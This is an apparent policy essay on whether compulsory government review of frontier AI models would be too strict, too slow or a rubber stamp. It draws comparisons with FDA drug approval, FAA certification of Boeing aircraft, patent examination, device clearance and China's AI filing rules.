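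Concern for its reputation can also make an agency strict before approval and lax afterward. Carpenter (2006), in *Reputation, Gatekeeping, and the Politics of Post-Marketing Drug Regulation*, observed that the FDA office that approved new drugs also had authority over them once they were on sale. That office had the least reason of anyone to reopen its own decisions. John Nestor, an FDA medical reviewer, told Congress in 1963 that his questions about past approvals met with indifference and even hostility. Carpenter admits that it is hard to prove that concern for reputation causes this reluctance.

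The FDA also lost much of its leverage once it approved a drug. As of September 2004, drug companies had not started 68% of the 1,191 follow-up studies they had promised. The agency could not fine them at the time. It could suspend a drug's approval, but that would have punished patients as well. In the Fable 5 case, by contrast, officials issued their order on June 12, three days after the release. No agency had publicly approved the model, so nobody in government had an earlier decision to defend. If an agency had formally approved it on June 9, the order would have been much more embarrassing for the government.

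An agency's overseers can also distort its work. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) studies an agency that writes rules for an overseer who can veto them but sees only part of the agency's effort. The agency puts too much work into what the overseer can see and too little into the rest. By analogy, a reviewer of AI models might demand a great deal of paperwork but test the models poorly, so developers would call it strict while safety researchers would call it lax.

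### How companies' choices change the errors

In the example, the share of dangerous models was fixed. In practice, it depends on which models companies choose to submit, and they take into account how the agency usually decides. If companies learn that everything passes, they have less reason to hold back a model that may be dangerous.

Carpenter and Ting modeled this as a game between a firm and a regulator. The firm has a rough private idea of how good its product is. It can run up to two trials, whose results the regulator also sees, and can apply for approval or give up at any stage. Trials and applications both cost money. The regulator has a higher standard than the firm and can only accept or reject. When both play their best, the regulator deters the worst products but can't reliably separate those just below its standard from those just above it. It accepts some doubtful applications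 and refuses others, so it approves some products it should reject and rejects some it should approve.

In this game, the regulator's mistakes also depend on the size of the firm. Trials are cheaper for large firms, which have more experience. When a large firm applies after a short period of testing, the regulator is reassured, because a firm with doubts could easily have afforded another trial. It therefore approves more bad products from large firms than from small ones. After long testing, it trusts small firms more and approves more of their bad products, because it infers that a small firm that kept paying for expensive trials believes in its product. In both cases, the regulator wrongly refuses fewer products from the firms it trusts more. Making applications more expensive also raises false approvals, because the regulator takes the willingness to pay as a sign of quality.

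Carpenter and Ting tested part of this on FDA approvals. Nobody can observe a bad approval directly, so they used serious later changes to a drug's label and withdrawals from the market in other highly developed countries as proxies. Among larger firms with long development times, errors fell as experience rose, as the theory predicts. An increase of one standard deviation in experience went with a drop of 9 percentage points in foreign withdrawals. The evidence for the prediction about short development times was weaker, reaching statistical significance only in a group of 18 drugs. They did not test false refusals, because too few drugs failed in the United States and succeeded elsewhere.

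The game also assumes that the regulator sees every trial. An AI developer can test a model in private, adjust it, and show officials only the last result. The regulator would then learn much less from the developer's decision to apply.

### One standard for unlike cases

Even without fear or favoritism, an agency can be too strict with some products and too lax with others if it applies one standard to very different products. Drug trials usually allow a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the figure that would minimize total harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer it was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual figure, and for prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. By this measure, the usual standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer drugs and somewhat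 too lax for prostate cancer drugs.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain the method in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, an earlier version of the study. They score the severity of a disease by adding deaths to years lived with disability, then dividing by the number of people who have the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The same formula gives 0.07 for the side effects of medical treatment, which they use as the harm per patient of approving a useless drug. Withholding a drug that works is therefore about ten times as bad as approving a useless one for pancreatic cancer, but slightly less bad than approving a useless one for prostate cancer.

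They then add the harm from the trial itself. Volunteers who take the drug suffer if it is bad, and a larger trial makes every patient wait longer if it is good. The best design is the combination of trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, that means 1,027 patients in each half of the trial, and for prostate cancer, 2,414. In the 2015 version, the best pass mark was above 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases and below it for the other five, which included diabetes and breast cancer. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) later applied the approach to medical devices.

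These figures are less precise than they look. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that each drug had a 50% chance of working before the trial began. Assuming 60% instead raises the best figure for pancreatic cancer from 27.9% to 51.2%. According to *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), the FDA's draft guidance on such methods treats these starting assumptions as information from before the study. Earlier trials can supply some of that information for a drug, but officials assessing a frontier model would have to guess from a handful of earlier releases.

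### What the calculations leave out

Counting errors misses any effect that approval has on public trust. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) examines how approval affects consumers' confidence in a product before they try it. Doctors who distrust new drugs stick with old ones, even when the new ones are better. Approval might also reassure companies that are reluctant to use a new AI model, but only if they believed that the agency had really checked it.

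The simple versions also allow only two choices. In 2026 officials had others, such as the limited preview of GPT-5.6 and the new filter on Fable 5. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge that approval isn't always a yes or a no, and suggest assigning each intermediate outcome its own level of harm.

Evidence may also arrive in sudden jumps. In *Dynamic Stochastic Learning in Regulatory Optimization*, Carpenter and Grimmer (2007) found that rare but stark events can raise a regulator's error rate when they come on top of a steady flow of data. Amazon's report on Fable 5 was such an event.

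The biggest problem with applying the drug calculations to AI models is who bears the risk. The patients who might suffer from a bad pancreatic cancer drug are the same people who would gain from a good one, and most of them will die soon without it, which is why the best standard for them is so lenient. A model that is very good at hacking helps its users but mostly harms people who never chose to use it. The harm also needn't grow with the number of users, as it does in the drug calculations, because one capable attacker may be enough to cause it. The pancreatic cancer result therefore gives little support to approving a dangerous model leniently because it is useful.

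## How much delay would approval add?

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, a commentary for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Castro notes that companies often develop AI models in months, while the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. He expects government review to add delay, uncertainty and compliance costs, which would lead companies to experiment less. He also argues that foreign developers would face fewer constraints, and that anyone could still download their open models.

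In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Lyons (2026) is less concerned with delay. He argues that meeting the requirements would be expensive and would push companies to make their products more alike, leaving fewer ways to compete. If he is right, even approval within a week could do harm, because some models would never get built.

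Measuring the delay requires separating the time an agency adds from the time a company would need anyway to test and fix its product. It also requires looking for products that never reach the market, and the best evidence on those comes from drugs.

### New drugs after 1962

Before 1962, a US drug company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to refuse it. Amendments passed in 1962 added a requirement to prove that the drug worked, removed the time limit, and gave the FDA control over human trials. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted drugs built on a single chemical that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 of these drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

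The law might not have caused this fall, so Peltzman estimated how many drugs would have appeared without it. He fitted an equation to the years 1948 to 1962:

*n* = *a* + *bX* + *cP* − *kN*

Here *n* is the number of new drugs in a year, *X* measures prescriptions sold, *P* measures spending on doctors, and *N* is the number of drugs companies had already introduced. Peltzman estimated the constants *a*, *b*, *c* and *k* from the data. He assumed that a larger market supports more drugs, and that companies introduce new ones to close the gap between the number they want and the number they have. His estimate of *k* was 0.67, meaning that companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. For the years after 1962, the equation predicts about 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than companies introduced.

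Peltzman then compared the benefits patients lost because good drugs never reached the market with the money they saved by not buying useless ones. He found that the losses were much larger, and put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

He also found little sign that the law had screened out bad drugs in particular. The American Medical Association doubted the effectiveness or value of 16 out of 80 drugs from 1960–62 and 9 out of 94 from 1964–70. The share had halved, but Peltzman thought this could be chance. He also calculated that waste had fallen only about as much as the benefits from new drugs. He concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect.

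The forecast is the weakest part of the study. The number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's equation accounts for that drop and predicts a recovery, but it is based on only 15 years of data and leaves out how promising the science was. If companies were running out of easy discoveries, the number would have stayed low even without the law.

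A comparison with Britain provides a rough check on Peltzman's estimate. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British ones in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. That is a fall of 54% relative to Britain, compared with the 66% fall that Peltzman's equation implies for the later period. He thought the comparison understated the damage, because British companies also wanted to sell in the United States and would have dropped some drugs that could not cover the cost of American approval. Because the American number fell relative to Britain's, a worldwide shortage of ideas cannot easily explain the whole fall.

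Most of the cost that Peltzman found came from drugs that never reached the market, which supports Lyons more than a complaint about slow officials. The cost also depended on what companies had to prove. According to Castro, Kevin Hassett wanted AI models to be "proven safe" before release. Proving safety would be a much heavier burden than giving government testers access for a month, and it could discourage companies from developing some models at all.

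Peltzman left drug safety out of his calculation, and thalidomide shows why that matters. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell the sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more. In November 1961, the West German manufacturer withdrew the drug after doctors linked it to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Some American doctors had received it for experimental use, but the FDA never allowed it on the market.

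Kelsey did this under the old law, so the case supports approval before sale but doesn't show that the 1962 additions were justified. She had not discovered the birth defects herself. The delay worked because patients in other countries were already taking the drug, and evidence about them arrived while she waited. If a company holds an AI model back everywhere, reviewers will learn only from their own tests and from whoever has early access.

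### How the FDA became faster

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency committed to deadlines. Federal auditors at the General Accounting Office (2002) found in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Much of the earlier delay had therefore come from a lack of staff and deadlines, which Congress could fix while keeping the approval step.

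Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster reviews, by getting drugs to market sooner, gave patients and companies benefits equivalent to between 140,000 and 310,000 life-years. Even on extreme assumptions, they found that no more than about 56,000 life-years were lost to drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. This comparison leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market. There is a separate dispute about whether the deadlines made reviewers careless.

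By the 2000s the FDA was faster than its European and Canadian counterparts. *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2012) compared new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010. The median total review took 322 days at the FDA, 366 at the European Medicines Agency and 393 at Health Canada. Of the 190 drugs approved in both the United States and Europe, the FDA approved 121 first. Companies may have applied in the United States first, so review speed may not explain all of that lead. Even 322 days would be a long time in AI. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 56 days after the general release of GPT-5.6.

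A product that is the first of its kind may have to wait longer. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first high-risk medical device of a new type spent 34% longer in approval than the next one, or about 7.2 months more. This is the opposite of the advantage Carpenter found for early drugs. The extra wait shrank considerably once the FDA had published objective guidelines for that type of device, and it had little to do with how new the technology was.

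This result is more useful for AI than the average length of a drug review. Frontier models are often the first to have some dangerous ability, and reviewers have no public standard for judging it. Publishing a standard could therefore shorten reviews even if the tests took just as long, because companies could prepare the right evidence in advance.

### Boeing's long waits

Boeing's recent aircraft took close to, or longer than, the upper end of Castro's range of five to nine years. But those years include design work, repairs and test flights that Boeing had to complete, so they are a poor measure of how long the FAA spent reviewing the results.

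The certification program for the Boeing 737 MAX 7, the smallest of the four MAX models, began in 2018, according to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7*, from the news site AVweb. The FAA approved the plane on August 3, 2026, when Boeing had already assembled about 30 of them. The FAA (2026) describes "almost a decade of extensive review," including direct work on flight controls and warnings to pilots. After two crashes of another MAX model in 2018 and 2019, Congress and accident investigators called for changes, and the FAA required some of them in the MAX 7.

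One cause of delay was clearly a design flaw. The engine anti-ice system could overheat and make the engine's outer casing break apart. Boeing asked the FAA for a temporary exemption so that the MAX 7 could enter service before Boeing had a permanent fix. Senator Duckworth (2024) opposed the exemption in a January letter, noting that Boeing did not expect a permanent fix until 2026. FlightGlobal reported that Boeing withdrew its request five days later and promised to fix the problem during certification.

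Without an approval step, Boeing could probably have sold the aircraft earlier, with the faulty system. The approval step did add delay, but it also gave passengers a safer engine, so it would be wrong to count those two years as time lost to paperwork.

The larger MAX 10 had some of the same problems. Its target date slipped several times over six years, mainly because of supply chain trouble, the aftermath of the crashes and the anti-ice system, according to Vasile (2026), *737 MAX 10 Certification Coming ‘Very Soon,’ Boeing CEO Says*. Boeing made nearly 1,000 test flights. On September 16, 2026, its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said that "all the real work is done now", with flight testing complete and only documents remaining.

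The FAA approved the MAX 10 on October 20 (Haynes, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification*). Ortberg had spoken 34 days earlier, when Boeing still owed the FAA about three documents. Those 34 days are the clearest example of time spent on final review, and they are a tiny part of the aircraft's delay. They were still expensive, since customers had ordered 1,555 of the aircraft. The approval also triggered new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

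The FAA seems to bear more of the blame for delays to the 777X, a large long-haul jet that Boeing launched in 2013 and originally hoped to deliver in 2020. But the first delay came from durability problems with the new General Electric engines, which pushed the first flight from mid-2019 to early 2020, according to One Mile at a Time's *Boeing 777X Deliveries Delayed Again, As Certification Issues Drag On Into 2027*.

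In October 2025 Boeing moved the first delivery from 2026 to 2027 and took a $4.9 billion charge. Ortberg blamed the certification process and said Boeing had found no new technical problems, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Boeing pushes 777X jet deliveries to 2027 amid certification delays* (2025). AVweb's *Boeing Pushes 777X to 2027, Takes $4.9 Billion Charge* attributes the change to slower FAA authorizations for test flights. This is therefore the year of delay that the FAA is most likely to have caused. But the explanation came from Boeing, and the FAA may have been slow because it wanted better evidence.

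By September 2026 a technical problem was again causing delay. A seal in the engines needed more testing, and Boeing could not begin the tests for long flights far from an airport until it had a plan to certify the seal. According to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026), Ortberg said the FAA still had not authorized Boeing to complete the certification flights as of October 27. In September Boeing still expected to deliver the first aircraft in 2027, but Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* describes certification as heading for another delay.

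Boeing's experience suggests how a 30-day review could become much longer, though it does not support a forecast that AI reviews would take years. If the agency finds a serious problem that takes the company three months to fix, the model will be three months late even if the agency works very quickly.

### China already approves AI services

China has required approval for many public AI services since August 2023. Its interim rules on generative AI apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, a category that includes nearly every general chatbot. Officials call the procedure "filing," but a company may not open such a service to the public until the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, accepts its filing.

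The company first tests its own model. Under a technical standard from February 2024, it inspects at least 4,000 samples of its training data and builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It then puts at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The company sends the results to the provincial office of the regulator. Officials there review the application and test the model, then pass the application to the national office, which decides and publishes the names of approved services.

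The regulator had approved 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. It does not publish the number of refusals or the waiting times, so the best evidence on waiting comes from individual companies. *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (Financial Times, 2024) reported that one company in Hangzhou failed on its first attempt without a clear explanation and needed months to pass. The search company Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on August 31, more than five months later. Some of that time may have gone to improving the product, and the rules were new.

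So a government can approve hundreds of AI services without stopping the industry. But the Chinese review is a poor guide to how long a test for dangerous hacking would take. It largely checks for forbidden content with a question bank, which is much quicker to run than an attack on a simulated company network. Companies can also avoid some of the delay, because they can develop models without approval as long as they don't offer them to the Chinese public, and they can publish a model's weights for users abroad.

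### What 14, 30 or 90 days would cost

The American dispute has been over much shorter periods than drug or aircraft approval takes. Some people in the industry had pushed for a maximum of 14 days before Trump cut it from 90 days in the May draft to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR. These three numbers are a reasonable starting point for estimating how much delay a compulsory review would add.

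Recent releases give a rough idea of how quickly a model becomes outdated. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 56 days after GPT-5.6, and Anthropic took 105 days to go from Fable 5 to Opus 5.5. The table uses these two intervals and a slower one of 180 days to show how much of a model's time as its company's newest would be lost if the review delayed the model but not its successor.

| Time between releases | 14-day delay | 30-day delay | 90-day delay |
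|---|---|---|---|
| 56 days | 25% | 54% | All of it |
| 105 days | 13% | 29% | 86% |
| 180 days | 8% | 17% | 50% |

At the fastest pace, a company that waited 90 days would have a newer model ready before it could sell the old one, so the industry's objection to the May draft is understandable. But the percentages are upper estimates of the commercial loss, because customers keep using older models after a new one appears. Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 also belong to different product lines, so one did not simply replace the other.

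If every model waits 30 days for review, its successor also arrives 30 days late, so each model still gets its full time as the newest. Customers get each model 30 days later than they could have, but the delays don't add up from one release to the next. The percentages in the table fit better when the government reviews one unusually capable model and lets the next, smaller update through without a wait.

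Companies also hold models back on their own. OpenAI paused Astra for about a month before launch because of its safety rules. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to its latest model. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company wanted better safeguards against misuse and might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of a frontier model while it improved its monitoring.

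If the government tests the model during such a pause, the review adds delay only if it lasts longer than the company would have waited anyway, and then only by the difference. A review of 14 or 30 days would have fitted within Anthropic's six-week pause, while a 90-day review would have added 48 days. With OpenAI's month-long pause, a 90-day review would have added about 60 days. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made a similar argument for the signed order when he said that companies could take part in a 30-day review without delaying their releases.

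The two periods may overlap only partly. Reviewers can test a model's hacking ability while the company is still working on its safeguards, but they can test the safeguards only once those exist. Anthropic still had to finish the classifiers that catch misuse. A government team could have done most of its work during the six weeks and would then have needed some more days to test the new classifiers. If the review could start only after the company had finished everything, it would delay the release by the full 14, 30 or 90 days.

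The signed order also allows delays outside the 30 days. It sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered or for agreeing on the trusted partners who get it next. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited preview after the government had had it for about a month, so a company that takes "up to 30 days" to mean it can launch publicly on day 31 may have to wait longer.

Staffing could matter as much as the official limit. If each of the five developers in voluntary testing released a covered model every 105 days, reviewers would receive about 17 a year. One team taking 30 days per model could finish 12, so the queue would grow by about five models a year. Two teams could keep up on average, but they would still fall behind when several companies submitted models in the same week. The drug user fees suggest that money for reviewers would help.

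A fixed delay also does less harm than an uncertain one of the same average length, because companies and their customers can plan around it. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for 18 days without warning, and an agency that always took 30 days might well have harmed them less.

### Would Chinese developers benefit?

The risk consultancy RANE argues that limits on releasing and exporting American models could slow innovation and help Chinese rivals develop and sell their own. This objection is stronger against some kinds of delay than others.

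If American companies are six months ahead and every American release waits 30 days, the lead in products on sale shrinks to about five months and stays there. A 90-day wait would cut it to about three months. The lead in research need not shrink, because a company can keep using the model internally and training its successor while it waits. It would shrink if the company lost enough revenue that it had to buy less computing power, or if it could not improve the next model without seeing how the public used this one. A rule that also restricted internal use would slow research much more than a rule that covered only public release.

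A hold could also slow Chinese competitors, because they can't begin distilling an American model until they have access to it. The effect depends on how much they rely on distillation. China's own approval requirement offsets only part of the American delay, because it applies to services for the Chinese public, and American and Chinese companies compete mostly outside that market.

Castro's point about open models is harder to answer. If a foreign model that anyone can download has the same dangerous ability, holding back the American one deprives its users of it for a while and protects almost nobody, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5. But the argument fails for a model that can do something no available model can, because a month's delay gives defenders a month to repair their systems before attackers anywhere have the tool. An agency could reduce the burden on American companies by first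 checking what foreign models can already do, then reviewing only models that go clearly beyond them.

Sudden interruptions threaten foreign sales more than a wait before launch does. A bank in Seoul that gets access to an American model a month late loses a month of use. But if the bank has built its software around that model and the US government then cuts off access in an afternoon, the bank has a good reason to choose a Chinese model that it can run on its own computers.

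## When does approval become a rubber stamp?

An agency can avoid long delays by approving almost everything. Approval becomes a rubber stamp when the agency's decisions hardly depend on what its reviewers find. This can happen when the agency doesn't have enough staff to meet its deadlines, or when a rule makes it justify every refusal. An agency can also approve products because they resemble older ones, or because the company promises to supply the missing evidence later.

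### A high approval rate proves little

An agency can review AI models seriously and still approve every one, because companies that expect a serious review may repair or shelve dangerous models before submitting them. Suppose companies have ten models almost ready, three of them dangerous. Expecting a serious review, they repair two of the dangerous models and shelve the third, and the agency approves all nine it receives. If they instead know that the agency never refuses anything, they submit all ten unchanged, and it approves them all. The approval rate is 100% in both cases, but the serious review kept three dangerous models from the public.

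Drug companies do a lot of this filtering. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) reports that the FDA approves about 60% of applications for new drugs, but that about 90% of the drugs that enter human trials never win approval. Companies therefore abandon most unsuccessful drugs before applying for approval.

For *Is the Patent Office a Rubber Stamp?* (2008), Lemley and Sampat followed 9,960 patent applications filed with the US Patent and Trademark Office in January 2001. By June 2008, 70.5% had become patents and applicants had abandoned 27.3% (Lemley and Sampat, *Examiner Characteristics and the Patent Grant Rate*, 2008). Some applicants gave up because they could not overcome an examiner's objections, others for reasons such as going out of business. A draft of *Is the Patent Office a Rubber Stamp?*, quoted in *Grant rates in the patent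 office* (2007), put rejections at 15–20% of applications. For about 40% of the patents issued, the applicant first had to amend the claims, presumably to narrow them.

"Is the Patent Office a Rubber Stamp?" (Lemley and Sampat, 2008) concluded that the US patent office was not one. The paper could not determine whether the office granted too many patents, because nobody knew how many applications deserved one. The fields best known for bad patents, such as software and business methods, had the lowest grant rates. Examiners in those fields may have refused more applications and still approved more bad ones, because the applications were worse.

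A more informative test is whether reviewers approve models more often when they have less time. If they do, some of those approvals are due to time pressure.

### Deadlines

The deadlines that Congress and the FDA agreed on in 1992 made drug reviews much faster, but may also have made some reviews careless. The FDA promised to decide on 90% of applications on time, which now means within six months for priority drugs and ten months for most others. Missing the targets put tens of millions of dollars in company fees at risk. Once a deadline had passed, reviewers had less reason to hurry, since the drug could no longer count toward the year's target.

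*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug in a given month if it had not already done so. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, this chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen nearly twelvefold. Drugs submitted before 1992 showed no such peak. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from twelve months to ten in 1997, the peak moved with it. This pattern is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

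It is much less certain whether the hurry made drugs less safe. *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, looking for later withdrawals and new "black-box" warnings, the most serious kind the FDA puts on a label. It originally reported serious problems with 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others.

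The FDA then found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's records had also missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others. These are about 13 and 11 drugs, so moving a handful from one group to the other would change the result substantially.

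The 2012 study used a longer sample and found a similar pattern. For a drug approved in the two months before its deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that reviewers were cutting short the last stage of review, when they settle the label and decide how to warn doctors about risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected for both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant." Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had a stake in the dispute, but the FDA had already been right about some of the errors in 2008. There is strong evidence that deadlines bunch approvals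 together, but the evidence that bunching harms patients could easily be wrong.

Cohen and colleagues used another approach that does not depend on the official deadlines. Reviewers in many countries approve far more drugs in December than in other months, perhaps to finish pending work before the new year. In the United States, December accounted for about 15% of approvals from 1980 to 2016, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly. Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved in other months of the same year. The gap was wider in years when December had a larger share of approvals. Drugs approved in December were not more novel, and the difference remained after adjusting for how widely patients used each drug.

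According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, an FDA spokesperson responded that before the 1992 law almost 40% of approvals came in December, and that they had been more evenly spread since. This is a fair point about the number of approvals, but it doesn't explain the extra adverse effects, because the study compared drugs approved in the same year. Still, reports of adverse effects are a poor measure of harm, since many cases go unreported and a report doesn't prove that the drug was to blame.

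A hurried agency could also get through its applications by refusing them. Cohen and colleagues suggest that it approves them instead because the public counts approvals and nobody can see the injuries that refusals prevent. Companies and patients object to a refusal immediately, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. Cohen and colleagues add that hurried approvals might do some good if the agency is normally too strict.

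### When the agency has to justify a refusal

A patent examiner who runs out of time has to grant the patent, because the law presumes that an application qualifies unless the examiner can explain why it doesn't. Even after what the office calls a "final rejection", the applicant can amend the application or file a new version of it. Roughly three-quarters of applicants end up with at least one patent, according to Lemley (2015) in *Can the Patent Office Be Fixed?*

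Patent examiners spend about 19 hours on an application, often spread over several years. In that time they read it, search for earlier inventions, write their objections, answer the applicant's arguments and often interview the applicant's lawyer. The search takes the most time. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner usually has to find several older documents that together cover it, then explain why a skilled person would have combined them.

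*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) measures the effect of review time by following individual examiners through their promotions, using 1.4 million applications. When the patent office promotes examiners, it also expects them to work faster. For applications about artificial intelligence, an examiner at the lowest grade studied gets 45.1 hours and one at the highest gets 23.4. As an examiner's time fell by about half, the share of applications granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. Examiners searched less and made fewer rejections for obviousness. Owners renewed the extra patents less often, and later patents cited them less, which suggests that they were of lower quality.

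Senior examiners can also sign off on their own decisions, so they might grant more because nobody is checking. But several of the earlier promotions cut an examiner's hours without changing the supervision, which allowed Frakes and Wasserman to separate the two effects. They estimated that if every examiner had as much time as those at the lowest grade, the overall grant rate would fall by about 14 points. They had to assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. Their evidence is still better than that from the drug studies, because they used a very large sample and compared each examiner with the same person at an earlier grade. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) later published the study in an economics journal.

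### Approval by resemblance

Most medical devices that need the FDA's permission reach the American market without going through its full approval process. Under section 510(k) of the drug and device law, a company can instead show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The new device must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety question. The company usually does not have to run a clinical trial. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent about 20 hours on such a review, compared with 1,200 hours on a full approval.

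The comparison device may itself have reached the market by resembling an older one. The chain can lead back to devices sold before 1976, when Congress introduced the system, and the FDA had never tested many of those for safety. Small differences between successive devices can add up to a large difference between the newest and the oldest. DePuy's ASR XL hip implant reached American patients by this route without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after British records showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years.

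Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, looked at the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered most serious because the device could cause serious injury or death. The FDA had cleared 80 of the devices (71%) because they resembled earlier devices, and had fully approved only 21 (19%). Most of the rest were exempt from review.

Cleared devices' 71% share of the recalls doesn't show that the 510(k) route is less safe, because far more devices take it. The Government Accountability Office (2009) counted about 12,000 510(k) clearances from 2003 to 2007, and only 217 original applications for full approval. If each device had been equally likely to face a recall, cleared devices would have made up more than 71% of the total. This doesn't show that the quick route is safer either, because full approval is mostly for riskier products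 such as pacemakers. Zuckerman and colleagues did establish that the FDA was using the quick route for devices that could kill people if they failed.

An Institute of Medicine committee went further in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). It concluded that the 510(k) process could not serve as a test of safety and effectiveness, because a new device's resemblance to an older one does not show that the older one was safe or effective. The committee recommended replacing the process, but the FDA kept it. The committee also said that it had found no evidence of a general crisis of unsafe devices.

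### Approval now, evidence later

The FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer or feel better. Under accelerated approval, which began in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic, the company shows that the drug improves something easier to measure, such as the level of virus in the blood, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It has to confirm the benefit in a later trial. For HIV, this gave patients effective drugs years earlier.

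In March 2019, Biogen stopped two large trials of its Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm because early results suggested that they would fail. When Biogen analyzed more of the data, one trial seemed to show a small benefit at a high dose and the other did not. In November 2020, the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the favorable trial could count as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, none voted yes, and one was uncertain.

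The FDA approved Aduhelm anyway in June 2021, relying on evidence that the drug removed amyloid plaques, protein deposits found in the brains of Alzheimer's patients. *Written Testimony of Reshma Ramachandran*, submitted to Congress, objected that nobody had validated this measure and that the advisers had also raised serious safety concerns. The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to report the trial that would test whether the drug helped patients.

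In a December 2022 report, two House committees called the FDA's approval process for Aduhelm "rife with irregularities." The FDA had considered the drug for ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to the accelerated route after about three weeks of review. In January 2024 Biogen abandoned Aduhelm and ended the trial meant to confirm its benefit, so the evidence promised at approval never arrived. Biogen said it wanted to use the money elsewhere and had not acted out of concern about safety or effectiveness.

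Amyloid removal was a reasonable thing to measure, since a related drug, Leqembi, later slowed patients' decline modestly in a full trial. The FDA erred by treating a possible benefit as likely after its advisers had found the best evidence unconvincing.

Across all drugs, the record on promised trials is mixed. In 2022 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had unfinished trials, and that 35 of the 104 were past their planned completion dates. FDA staff had earlier said that 88% of required follow-up studies in general were on schedule in 2015. Congress gave the agency the power in 2007 to fine companies that fail to follow up, but according to The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health site, the agency admitted that it had never done so.

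### Would a review of AI models go the same way?

ABC News reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, has been losing staff, but gives no headcount. If each employee costs $250,000 a year including overhead, the center's $10 million budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. If five developers submit about 17 covered models a year, the budget comes to about $590,000 per model.

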